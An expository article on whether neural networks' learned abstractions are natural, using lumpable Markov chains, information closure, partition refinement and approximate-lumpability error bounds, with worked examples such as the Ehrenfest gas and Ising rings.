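# Testing whether learned abstractions are natural using lumpability and causal-state theory

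## What it means for a description to be self-contained, and why it matters for learned concepts

A coarse description of a system is self-contained, or closed, when its own past predicts its future as well as full knowledge of the system would. The usual example is a gas near equilibrium. A full description gives the position and velocity of every molecule, while a coarse one gives only the pressure, volume and temperature. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* (2024) that no forecast of these three quantities can be more accurate than one based on their present values.

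Computer programs work the same way. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the command c=a+b. The value of c depends on a and b, and the state of the electrons in the transistors makes no further difference. A programmer can therefore predict what the program will do without measuring a voltage.

Neural networks also produce coarse descriptions. An image network turns millions of pixels into a much shorter list of numbers, some of which track things like edges, faces or apples. Some AI researchers suspect that different networks, and people too, learn much the same descriptions because the structure of the world makes certain descriptions better than others. Closure is one candidate for what makes them better. It is attractive because exact mathematics for it already exists in the theory of lumpable Markov chains, causal-state theory and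 the renormalisation group of physics. How far that mathematics supports the researchers' suspicion depends on the exact claim, and people often conflate several.

### The basic terms, on a gas of two molecules

Rosas and colleagues discuss a standard toy gas, the Ehrenfest model, in which molecules hop between two connected chambers. Two molecules are enough here. At each tick, one of them is chosen at random and changes chamber with probability one half. The full state specifies which chamber each molecule is in, so there are four possible states.

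This is a Markov chain: the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, and earlier history adds nothing. The fully detailed series is the micro-process, X. Now suppose an observer writes down only how many molecules are in the left chamber. The rule that turns a full state into a count is a coarse-graining, f, because it maps several detailed states to one coarse state, and the series of counts is the macro-process, Z = f(X). The table of probabilities for going from each state to each other state is the transition matrix. For the count it looks like this:

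| Present count | Next count 0 | Next count 1 | Next count 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the count starts at 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, it has those same probabilities at every later tick, so they are the stationary distribution.

A count of 1 covers two detailed states, since either molecule could be the one on the left. Both lead to the same probabilities for the next count, so knowing which molecule is on the left doesn't improve the prediction, and the count is closed.

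Now suppose the observer records even less, only whether the left chamber is empty. When the chamber has just become occupied, the chance that it will be empty at the next tick is 1/4. If it stays occupied for another tick, the chance falls to 1/6, and after another to 3/20, because a long occupied stretch makes it likelier that both molecules are inside. The history of the record therefore matters, so this description is not closed. Even the whole history usually predicts less well than looking at the molecules, which would show the chance to be exactly 1/4 or exactly 0. This is an example of a hidden Markov model, in which the observer sees only a function of a Markov chain's state (or, in many applications, a noisy signal from it). Shalizi and Moore note that coarse-graining does not generally preserve the Markov property, so the count is an exception in preserving it.

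Entropy and mutual information put numbers on this. Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, with one bit for a fair coin toss. The count has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Once the observer knows the present count, 1.25 bits of uncertainty about the next count remain. The difference, 0.25 bits, is the mutual information, I, between the present count and the next. Knowing the full state instead of the count also leaves 1.25 bits. In general, and allowing for memory, a macro-process is closed when

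I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

at every distance into the future. Rosas and colleagues call this condition information closure.

For real gases, the macroscopic state takes far fewer bits to specify than the microscopic state. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, so that only its internal energy fluctuates. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict what comes after the next millisecond step. Specifying the microscopic state takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. How well macroscopic readings predict later ones also depends on the time step. If someone reads the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, the earlier readings have no predictive value.

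A network's features fit the same scheme. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input. Such a function is a coarse-graining of the input if it gives many inputs the same value. A researcher can also treat a feature as a coarse-graining of the activations, which are the outputs of all the network's units. Most features take continuous values, however, so two inputs will hardly ever match exactly. The researcher must first round the values or sort them into groups, and the result of a closure test may depend on how they do it.

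### Two hypotheses about convergence

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He divides it into three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters "far away" from it. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, though in a set of slides Wentworth makes the claim only about most human concepts. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth treats the first two parts as empirical and expects much of the progress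 on the third to come from theorems.

Wentworth's summary of a gear has to be informative about other parts of the world, whereas a closed description has to be informative about its own future. The two requirements overlap in cases like the gas and are easy to confuse. Wentworth's later theory of natural latents also deals only with relations between the parts of a system.

In machine learning, Huh and colleagues propose the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks, even with different training objectives and kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They treat a photograph and its caption as two projections of the same underlying events, so a good model of photographs and a good model of captions should come to agree about which inputs are similar to which. The hypothesis does not require any single feature of one network to match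 a feature of another. Their mathematical argument assumes that each observation corresponds one-to-one to the event behind it, but they concede that real sensors and captions lose information, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts. The evidence is mixed. Agreement between language and vision models reached 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) attributes much of the reported global agreement to the width and depth of the networks, although agreement about near neighbours holds up.

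This matters in practice to people who worry about advanced AI. Human goals concern things like trees and other people, not arrangements of particles, so anyone who wants an AI system to pursue a human goal has to specify it in terms of concepts. If the system already has roughly the human concepts, engineers can look for them inside it and refer to them when specifying the goal. Erik, Leon and Lawrence argue in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed critique of Wentworth's programme, that interpretability research, which tries to read a network's internal workings, would then be much more likely to succeed. If we were especially lucky, the shared concepts would include human values. If the hypothesis is false, they suggest, more effort should go into making AI systems use human concepts.

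It also matters why the concepts agree. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) compares shared concepts to the similar bodies of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures and both depend on having a spine. Image classifiers and people agree about ordinary pictures of apples, but adding carefully chosen noise that a person barely notices can make a classifier confidently label an apple as a toaster. If an AI system's concept of goodness matched the human one only in that way, the match could look excellent in ordinary use and fail once the system optimised hard for its own concept.

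### Closed, uniquely closed, and found

Three claims about a description are distinct: that it is closed, that it is the only or best closed description, and that different learners find it. A bus stop with a digital clock shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false.

The minutes on the clock are a closed description, because 17 follows 16 whatever the hour and whatever the voltages in the display. The hour and minute together are also closed, and so is whether the minute is odd or even. A passenger can choose among these descriptions by deciding what to predict. Suppose a bus is scheduled to leave at ten past every hour. The minutes are then the smallest closed description that predicts the wait until the next scheduled bus, because any coarser one would merge two moments with different waits.

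A learner may not find a self-contained description even when one exists. Someone could memorise 24 departure times, from 00:10 to 23:10, and predict every departure without forming the idea of "ten past". Agreement among learners also doesn't show that a concept is self-contained. Everyone at the stop has the concept of a late bus, but a record of past lateness will usually predict the next delay less well than a view of the traffic would.

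The toy gas shows that closure alone is a weak test of a concept. The number of molecules on the left is closed. So is the position of the first molecule, which neither determines the count nor follows from it. Whether the two molecules share a chamber is also closed, but only because the answer at each tick is a fresh coin toss, which neither the past nor full knowledge of the molecules helps predict. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise always passes the test in this way, and so does a constant description that assigns every state the same label. Nobody would call these good concepts, so a useful test must require something besides closure, such as the power to predict a quantity that somebody cares about.

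Physicists can describe the same fluid by its bulk averages or by densities that vary from place to place, and both theories work. Shalizi and Moore argue that the two theories answer different questions and that neither is more objective. This is a problem for any strong claim that a natural description is unique. It may be less of a problem for Wentworth, who needs only a limited set of natural concepts and can allow more than one level of description. Erik and colleagues state this limit as a separate claim, that the set is roughly discrete. It would include a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, but not an arbitrary weighted sum of the two.

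The inference that learners will find a set of abstractions because it is the best one has drawn the most direct criticism. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, in which a player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A program that has to be short will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half", but a program with enough memory can list what to do at each square. If the scoring changes to reward a white rim and a black centre, the useful categories change too. The post also allows that an objectively correct set of abstractions might exist without most minds arriving at it, much as general relativity may be the right account of gravity even though many intelligent agents never need it.

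Replying in the comments, Wentworth accepts that we should expect convergence only among systems that share most of an environment. He does not require them to have similar goals or constraints. He says that a failure to converge when these differ would be a standard way to falsify the hypothesis, provided the systems have fairly general capabilities. Weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions. This seems a fair answer to the grid game, where nothing rewards general capability, but it leaves open how general a system must be before its failure to converge would count against the hypothesis.

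### The world's dynamics and the network's own

A closure test must also specify which system it applies to. For a neural network, this could be the network itself or the system it models. For example, the variables in a weather-forecasting program are closed with respect to the computer, because the program's rules determine their next values from their present ones, whatever the transistors are doing in detail. But this doesn't guarantee that the variables are a closed description of the atmosphere, so the forecast may still be very poor.

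A researcher can test features against the world by treating the world as the micro-process and the network as a measuring instrument. The network processes a video frame by frame, and the researcher checks whether the feature values so far predict later values as well as the full scene would. A network that measured the temperature of a gas from each frame would pass, even if it carried nothing over from one frame to the next, because the predictability comes from the gas and not the network.

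To test the network's own dynamics, the researcher treats the activations as the micro-process and the weights as the law that updates them at each step. Rosas and colleagues analyze the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory made of on-off neurons. Its connection weights are computed from a set of stored patterns, so that the input to each neuron depends on the current activity only through its overlap with each pattern. Once the overlaps are known, the states of individual neurons don't improve the prediction of the next overlaps, so the overlaps are closed. This holds whether the stored patterns are photographs of faces or the results of coin tosses, so this kind of closure is not evidence that the network has learned anything true about the world.

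With language models, the two tests are easy to confuse, because a model's activations change as it reads, and the text it reads is part of the world's process. But the tests support different conclusions. Explaining a network's behaviour by its features alone, without looking at individual neurons, requires closure of the network's own dynamics. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about the structure of the world, so only the test against the world bears on it directly.

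## Exact lumpability: when a coarse description keeps its own dynamics

Researchers need a criterion they can check by calculation, whether they test features against the world or against the network itself. For Markov chains with finitely many states, there is an exact one. According to Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, John Kemeny and Laurie Snell coined the term "lumpability" for the case in which a coarse-grained chain keeps the Markov property.

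### The row-sum condition

A coarse-graining sorts the states of a chain into blocks, and the blocks together make up a partition. Take two states in the same block. For each of them, add up the probabilities of moving to any of the states in some target block. The chain is strongly lumpable if the two sums agree for every such pair of states and every target block. In symbols, for all blocks A and B, the sum

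Σ p(x → y), over all y in B,

must have the same value for every x in A. That value is then the probability of going from A to B in the coarse-grained chain.

Here is a chain with three states:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose an observer can't tell a from b. The rows for a and b differ, but both give a total probability of 0.8 for staying in the block {a, b} and 0.2 for moving to c. From c, the probability of entering the block is 0.6. The merged chain therefore has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and its transition probabilities don't depend on whether the system is in a or b.

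The condition is sufficient because it gives every state in block A the same probability of moving to block B. When the chain is known to be in A, its history and starting distribution can affect how likely it is to be in each state of A. But the probability of moving to B is an average over those states, and an average of equal numbers is the same whatever the weights. So neither affects that probability.

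The condition is also necessary. Suppose two states in A have different total probabilities of moving to B. Then the probability that the first move goes from A to B depends on which of the two states the chain starts in. Strong lumpability requires the same transition probabilities from every start, so it fails. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, states the result as the Kemeny–Snell theorem and notes that it carries over to continuous time, with transition rates in place of probabilities.

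The three-state chain has a second lumping. States a and c both move to b with probability 0.3, so merging them gives a two-state chain with rows (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Merging b with c fails because b moves to a with probability 0.1, while c moves to a with probability 0.3.

Neither of the two successful lumpings is a coarser version of the other, and they track different parts of the chain's dynamics. The gap between the probability of being in c and its long-run value shrinks to a fifth of its size at each tick, while the same gap for b shrinks to two fifths. These factors, 0.2 and 0.4, are eigenvalues of the full transition matrix. Doliwa, Siemaszko and Zalewski (2026), in *On Aggregation-Quantization Permutability Problem for Discrete-Time Markov Chains*, cite the general fact that every eigenvalue of a lumped chain is also an eigenvalue of the original chain.

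### The same test in bits

Entropy turns the row-sum condition into a single number, the lumping gap:

lumping gap = H(next Z | present Z) − H(next Z | present X).

The gap is how much less uncertain an observer would be about the next coarse state if they knew the present detailed state instead of just its block. Each state has a total probability of moving into each block, and it receives a penalty that is zero only when these totals match the average totals for its own block. The gap equals the average penalty, weighted by how often the chain visits each state.

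Geiger and Temmel prove that the gap is zero exactly when the chain is strongly lumpable, provided the chain is stationary, irreducible (every state can eventually be reached from every other) and aperiodic (the possible numbers of ticks between visits to a state have no common divisor greater than one). Without irreducibility, the chain might never visit some states, and the average would ignore them. The calculation uses only the stationary distribution, but the conclusion holds for every starting distribution.

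In the long run, the three-state chain spends a quarter of its time in a, half in b and a quarter in c. Three states allow only five partitions:

| Blocks | Lumping gap (bits) | Information the present block gives about the next (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 0 |
| {a, b} and {c} | 0 | 0.027 |
| {a, c} and {b} | 0 | 0.119 |
| {a} and {b, c} | 0.033 | 0.074 |
| {a}, {b} and {c} | 0 | 0.158 |

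The partition {a} and {b, c} fails the lumpability test but predicts its own next value better than {a, b} and {c}, which passes. A zero gap means only that also knowing the micro-state would not improve the prediction.

### Weak lumpability, or a coin tossed in advance

Weak lumpability requires only that the coarse-grained chain be Markov for at least one starting distribution. Rosas and colleagues show how weak this condition can be with a four-state chain. From states 1 and 3 the chain moves to 1 or 2, and from states 2 and 4 it moves to 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The observer sees A when the chain is in state 1 or 2, and B when it is in state 3 or 4.

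If all four states are equally likely at the start, the observer sees a sequence of fair coin flips. No record of past symbols, however long, improves the prediction of the next. But anyone who can see the state knows the next symbol for certain: it is A from states 1 and 3, and B from states 2 and 4. (One formula in the paper gives A from states 1 and 4, which is a misprint, since the matrix sends state 4 to B.)

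The chain can be pictured as a machine that tosses a coin, hides the result for one tick and then displays it. Its four states are the combinations of the displayed symbol and the hidden one. The display looks like pure noise to a viewer, but anyone who can also see the hidden symbol knows what will be displayed next. The lumping gap is 1 bit, the largest possible with two symbols. The row-sum condition also fails, because states 1 and 2 both display A, but state 1 leads to A with probability 1 and state 2 with probability 0. If the chain is certain to start in state 1, the probability of moving from A to A is 1 on the first move and 1/2 on later moves.

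Rosas and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the prediction into two steps. The observer first uses the record of symbols to estimate the current micro-state, then uses that estimate to predict the next symbol. In the coin machine, a longer record doesn't improve the estimate. In a strongly lumpable chain, a longer record may well improve the estimate, but this doesn't improve the prediction, because every state in the block leads to the same one.

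Chakraborty's lecture notes contain a chain that makes a useful comparison. It also has four states:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

As before, states 1 and 2 have the label A, and states 3 and 4 have the label B. Every row now gives each symbol a total probability of 0.5, so the chain is strongly lumpable, and the observer again sees fair coin flips. This time, looking behind the back panel would not help the observer predict the next symbol.

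Two systems can produce statistically identical records of Z even though Z is closed in one and not in the other, so data on Z alone can't distinguish them. Finding that a network feature's own history has no memory, or that a simple model fits that history perfectly, therefore doesn't show that the feature is closed. The researcher also has to check whether the micro-state predicts the feature's future better than the feature's own history does.

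### Symmetry as a source of lumpability

The Ehrenfest gas from the previous section has 2^N states when it contains N molecules instead of two. Suppose the left chamber holds k molecules, and the molecule picked at each tick moves with probability q. The left-chamber count then falls by one with probability qk/N and rises by one with probability q(N−k)/N. Neither probability depends on which molecules are on the left, so the row-sum condition holds and the count is a Markov chain with only N + 1 states. For 100 molecules in equilibrium, specifying the full state takes 100 bits, while specifying the count takes about 4.4 by Chakraborty's formula.

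Chakraborty traces this to symmetry. Relabelling the molecules doesn't change the rules of motion, and each block consists of exactly those states that relabelling can turn into one another. If a relabelling turns state x into state x′, it also turns each move from x into an equally likely move from x′, and it only shuffles the states of the target block among themselves. The total probability of moving into that block is therefore the same from x and x′. The same argument works for any symmetry of any chain.

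Doliwa and colleagues work through a random walk on the corners of a cube, where each step goes to one of the three neighbouring corners at random. The walker's distance from a chosen corner, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 edges, is itself a Markov chain. The walk is mathematically equivalent to a gas of three molecules, with each axis of the cube corresponding to one molecule.

In a symmetric system, the total can keep its own dynamics even when the parts interact. Requadt and Li (2026), in *Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements*, study ion channels, proteins in a cell membrane that open and close. Electrodes usually pick up only the total current through many channels. In the model, all channels follow the same rule, and each opens and closes at rates that depend on how many are open. The number of open channels is then a Markov chain, but the individual channels are Markov chains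 only if they don't influence one another. In recordings of ryanodine receptor channels from real cells, Requadt and Li found evidence of such interaction, with open channels making further openings less likely or closings more likely.

Only some symmetries make a coarse description closed. The Ising model is a simple model of a magnet, made of spins that point up or down. In the version that Rosas and colleagues use, one spin is picked at random at each step and flipped with a probability that depends on the change in energy. They show that the energy is closed if swapping any two spins leaves it unchanged. This is the case, for example, when every spin interacts equally with every other and there is no external field. The energy then depends only on how evenly the spins divide into up and down, and so does the probability of each change in energy.

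In the more familiar Ising model, spins interact only with their neighbours. Suppose six spins form a ring and the energy is proportional to the number of neighbouring pairs that disagree. A single down spin then has the same energy as a run of three down spins, because each arrangement has two disagreeing pairs. Flipping the single down spin removes both disagreements, but no single flip can lower the energy of the run of three. The row sums therefore differ, and the energy is not closed. Knowing the arrangement would allow a better prediction of the future energy than knowing only the present energy.

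Symmetry isn't required for lumpability either. In the three-state chain above, state a stays put with probability 0.5 and state b with probability 0.7, so no symmetry exchanges them, but the chain is still lumpable when they are merged.

### Finding the coarsest partition that keeps a distinction

If a description fails the test, an algorithm called partition refinement can find the smallest amount of detail that would repair it. The algorithm starts with blocks that keep only the distinction of interest. For each state, it computes the total probability of moving into each block, then splits any block whose states differ in these probabilities. It repeats this with the new blocks until none needs splitting.

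Suppose someone wants to know only whether the left chamber of the gas is empty. The initial blocks are "empty" and "occupied". Within the occupied block, only states with one molecule on the left can become empty at the next tick, so the algorithm splits them off. Among the remaining occupied states, only those with two molecules on the left can reach the one-molecule block at the next tick, so the algorithm splits them off next. After N − 1 splits, each block contains all the states with a particular number of molecules on the left. This number is the least an observer must track to have a lumpable description that shows whether the chamber is empty.

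The ring of six spins has 64 arrangements and four energy levels. One round of refinement splits the two middle levels, giving six blocks, partly because flipping a lone down spin lowers the energy, while flipping one spin in a longer run doesn't. A second round gives eight blocks, partly because a single flip can shrink a run of two to one but can't do the same to a run of three. Refinement stops at these eight blocks, which record the lengths of the runs of matching spins in order around the ring. This is the minimum detail needed for a lumpable description that includes the energy.

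The algorithm always returns the coarsest lumpable partition that keeps the chosen distinction. In any lumpable partition that keeps it, two states in the same block have equal total transition probabilities into each block, and therefore into any union of those blocks. The algorithm therefore doesn't separate the two states in any round.

Refinement is also fast relative to the number of states. *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (Wissmann, Dorsch and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best algorithms for Markov chains take time of order m log n, for n states and m transitions. They save time by checking totals only for the smaller pieces after each split. If two states have the same total into the old block and the same total into the smaller piece, then by subtraction they have the same total into the larger piece. Valmari and Franceschinis (2010), in *Simple O(m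 log n) time Markov chain lumping*, achieved this speed with a much simpler method than the one published in 2003. For a related problem with deterministic systems, *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that no algorithm that works by splitting blocks can beat order n log n. But even time proportional to n is too long for a large system. A gas of 100 molecules has about 10³⁰ states, so a person who spots the symmetry will do far better than the algorithm.

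Someone also has to choose the initial partition. If the algorithm starts from a single block containing every state, it stops at once, because every state stays inside that block with probability 1. With the row-sum condition, the resulting description therefore depends on the initial partition as well as on the chain. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) applies the same technique to a property called exact lumpability, which compares the probabilities of moves into states instead of out of them. In that case, the algorithm can start from one block and still find something to split.

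### Rare in general, and guaranteed in two cases

Lumpability is "the exception and not the rule", as Rosas and colleagues put it, because the row-sum condition requires exact equalities. Merging a and b in a three-state chain requires just one, that a and b have the same probability of moving to c. Sorting 100 states into 10 blocks requires 810 separate equalities, and randomly chosen transition probabilities would have zero chance of satisfying even one of them. Geiger and Temmel cite a theorem by Gurvits and Ledoux that the lumpable chains are "nowhere dense", which means that any region in the space of chains, however small, contains a smaller region with no lumpable chains in it.

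The equalities are also easy to break. If a's probability of moving to c rises from 0.2 to 0.21, and its probability of moving to b falls by the same amount, neither lumping is exact any longer. If one molecule of the gas is slightly less likely to change chambers than the others, the count is no longer exactly closed. The theorem doesn't show that closed descriptions are rare in nature, because real systems are not random draws and many have parts that are alike. But when probabilities are estimated from data, the totals will practically never match exactly, so applied work needs a measure of how nearly a chain is lumpable.

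Two partitions pass the lumpability test for any chain. One is the constant description from the previous section, which puts all the states in a single block. The other puts each state in its own block, so no block contains two states to compare. Both have a lumping gap of zero, so a search for the partition with the smallest gap can return a description that is useless because it either never changes or leaves nothing out. Rosas and colleagues mention that existing algorithms can similarly end at a coarse-graining that is pure noise, and they cite annealing procedures designed to prevent this.

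Geiger and Temmel exclude the two trivial partitions by assumption. This is reasonable for their theorems, but even a nontrivial lumpable partition need not be natural. In the walk on the cube, the distance from any corner is closed, since the corners are all alike. For the gas, this means that an observer can pick any arrangement of the molecules and count how many are now in a different chamber from their chamber in that arrangement. This count has the same transition probabilities as the ordinary one. Opposite arrangements give the same partition, so a gas of 100 molecules has 2⁹⁹ partitions of this kind. All are lumpable, and their current values predict their future values equally well. The ordinary count is special because other things depend on it, such as the pressure in the left chamber, and the transition matrix contains no information about pressure.

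## Approximate lumpability: measuring how far a description is from closed

A very small change to a chain can destroy exact lumpability and still leave the coarse description almost as useful as before. In the three-state chain of the previous section, a and b could merge because both moved to c with probability 0.2. Suppose b now moves to c slightly more often:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
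| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The chain now leaves the block {a, b} with probability 0.2 from a and 0.25 from b, so merging them is no longer exact. (Merging a and c still is.)

How much this matters depends on where the chain spends its time. In the long run it spends 27/104 of its time in a, 48/104 in b and 29/104 in c. An observer who knows only that the chain is in the block should therefore give a a probability of 27/75 = 0.36, and b a probability of 0.64. The average probability of leaving the block is

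0.36 × 0.2 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.232.

For an event with probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Given only the block, the uncertainty is h(0.232) = 0.7815 bits. Given the state, it is h(0.2) = 0.7219 bits in a and h(0.25) = 0.8113 bits in b, which average 0.7791 bits. The difference is 0.0024 bits, and it arises only when the chain is in the block, which is 75/104 of the time. The lumping gap is therefore about 0.0017 bits per step.

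This chain is hard to predict, so even a small loss in bits can matter. The full state gives only 0.0213 bits about the next block, and the present block gives 0.0196 bits. Merging a and b therefore loses about 8% of the information available about the next block.

The failure would be very hard to notice in a record of the blocks alone. Just after the chain enters {a, b}, its probability of leaving is 0.225. After a long stay, the probability rises to about 0.236, because the chain is then more likely to be in b. Using the whole record instead of just the present block would improve an observer's predictions of the next block by only about 0.00005 bits per step.

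Geiger, Petrov and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck*, treat this smaller number as the true error from replacing the record with a Markov chain. It is hard to calculate, so they minimise an upper bound, the lumping gap. Here the bound is about thirty times the error. In the coin machine of the previous section, the error is zero and the bound is 1 bit. But only the lumping gap shows whether knowing the micro-state would improve the forecast.

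### Error measures that disagree

Other measures compare probabilities directly. In *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping*, Timár, Ward and Simon (2026) use a matrix of differences. For each micro-state and block, they take the total rate of moving from the micro-state into the block and subtract the rate that the lumped model uses. The Frobenius norm of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is zero only when the lumping is exact.

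The lumped model with the smallest discrepancy gives every state in a block equal weight. In the perturbed chain, equal weights give a probability of 0.225 for leaving {a, b}, and their discrepancy is 0.050, compared with 0.052 for the stationary weights. But the model with equal weights spends 27.3% of its time in c, while the stationary weights reproduce the true figure of 27.9% exactly.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The merged model's leaving probability of 0.232 is off by 0.032 for a and 0.018 for b, so the model's worst-case total variation is 0.032. This worst-case measure does not depend on how often the chain visits each state.

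The measures can rank two descriptions of the same system in opposite orders. Consider a machine that is busy, idle or, occasionally, stalled:

| Now | Next busy | Next idle | Next stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Idle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stalled | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

One operator records only whether the machine is stalled, and another only whether it is idle. In the table below, the matrix discrepancy uses equal weights and the other two measures use stationary weights.

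| Record | Worst-case total variation | Matrix discrepancy | Lumping gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled or not | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Idle or not | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.005 |

The idle-or-not record merges "stalled" with "busy", although a stalled machine is much more likely than a busy one to be idle next. This causes a large forecast error when the machine is stalled, but that is only about 1% of the time, so it adds little to the average error. The stalled-or-not record doesn't distinguish a busy machine, which may stall at the next tick, from an idle one, which can't, so its forecasts are slightly wrong almost all the time. The idle-or-not record is therefore the better choice for someone who cares about the average forecast, but not for someone who has to know what happens after a stall.

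The matrix discrepancy agrees with total variation here, but it doesn't always, because it adds up errors over all the states. If a hundred states each have an error of 0.05 in the probability of moving between two blocks, the discrepancy is 0.71. If a single state has an error of 0.2, the discrepancy is 0.28, although the worst-case error is four times as large.

### From one step to many

All these measures cover only one step. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, derives what a small one-step error implies for longer forecasts. A transducer is a model with hidden states that takes actions as input and gives observations as output. An approximate reduction with error e assigns each state of a larger transducer to a state of a smaller one. For every state and action, the two models' probabilities for the next (merged) state and observation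 must differ by at most e in total variation, and so must their starting probabilities. If the observations are the block labels and there are no actions, the merged three-state chain is an approximate reduction with error 0.032.

The two models start at most e apart, and each step adds at most another e. After n steps, their probabilities for the whole sequence of observations therefore differ by at most (n + 1)e. Cifuentes then gives disagreement at n steps a weight of γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The weighted total is at most

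e(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = e/(1 − γ)².

For e = 0.032 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 3.2. This is informative because total variation can't exceed 1, which only limits the weighted total to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 320 and the limit is 100, so the bound is uninformative. In general, the bound is useful only when e is smaller than 1 − γ, which requires the analyst to give little weight to what happens more than about 1/e steps ahead.

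Without discounting, a small one-step error does not guarantee that long-run predictions will be close. Cifuentes gives a three-state model and a two-state model for which the one-step error can be made arbitrarily small, but the distance between their long-run predictions is always 1, the maximum. Coins show how this can happen. It is hard to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.501 after a few tosses, but after ten million tosses the share of heads will almost certainly show which coin it is.

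A forecast of where the system will be at one time is often much more accurate than a forecast of the whole sequence. In the perturbed chain, each tick adds at most 0.032 to the forecast error but also shrinks the existing error to about a sixth of its size. The merged model's forecast of the block is therefore never off by more than 0.04, however distant the time being forecast. This bound depends on the influence of the chain's past fading over time. If a machine breaks permanently with probability 0.001 per tick, a model that leaves out breakage will be almost perfect for the next tick and almost always wrong after 10,000 ticks.

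How the analyst builds the smaller model also affects which long-run quantities it preserves. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026) describes a method that preserves the average time a chain spends in a block before leaving and the probabilities of where it goes next. In its main example, however, the probability of ever reaching a particular state is 7/8 in the full chain and 5/6 in the reduced one. The paper bounds such errors using numbers calculated for the blocks alone, without solving the full chain.

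### Why slow variables are nearly closed

Coarse descriptions often work even though exact lumpability is fragile. This is partly because many systems change quickly in some respects and slowly in others.

Imagine a walker in a house with two rooms. Each room has a spot by the door and a spot in the far corner. At each tick, a walker in the corner stays or moves to the door with equal probability. A walker by the door goes to the corner with probability 0.5, stays with probability 0.49 and goes through to the other room with probability 0.01. The room alone isn't a closed description, because only a walker by the door can leave at the next tick. But the difference soon fades:

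| Ticks ahead | In the other room, from the corner | In the other room, from the door | Information from the room alone (bits) | Lumping gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 0.72 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 31.3% | 31.7% | 0.10 | 0.00001 |

The walker's position within the room has little effect on where in the room it is a tick or two later, and it typically stays in the room for a couple of hundred ticks. Its earlier position therefore hardly matters by the time it leaves, so an observer can predict the room ten ticks ahead well without knowing the position.

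Herbert Simon and Albert Ando called systems of this kind "nearly decomposable" in the early 1960s. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) describes the Markov version as several separate chains joined by transitions of very low probability. Chemists call a group of molecular shapes "metastable" if a molecule moves quickly among them but seldom leaves the group. They build Markov models with a few states, each of which is one such group.

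*An approximation theory for Markov chain compression* (Fornace and Lindsey, 2025) bounds the error of such models for reversible chains, which look statistically the same when run backwards. Its method selects a small number of states, builds a reduced model from them and uses it to approximate the probability of going from any state to any other in time t. The error is at most about 0.83 ε/t, where ε is roughly the slowest timescale that the selected states fail to capture. The bound is therefore useless when t is much shorter than ε, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. A version in which the reduced model is itself a Markov chain has a weaker bound, which grows with the number of selected states.

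Fornace and Lindsey's bounds don't require a clear separation between slow and fast processes. Some of the bounds that Hilder, van Meurs and Sharma (2026) prove in *Non-equilibrium functional inequalities for finite Markov chains* don't require it either, and their results also cover chains that aren't reversible. In their approach, the accuracy of a reduced model depends on how quickly the chain mixes within each block, and they turn this into a criterion for judging a coarse-graining. In the two-room example, the sooner the walker's position within a room stops depending on where it was earlier, the less is lost by tracking only the room.

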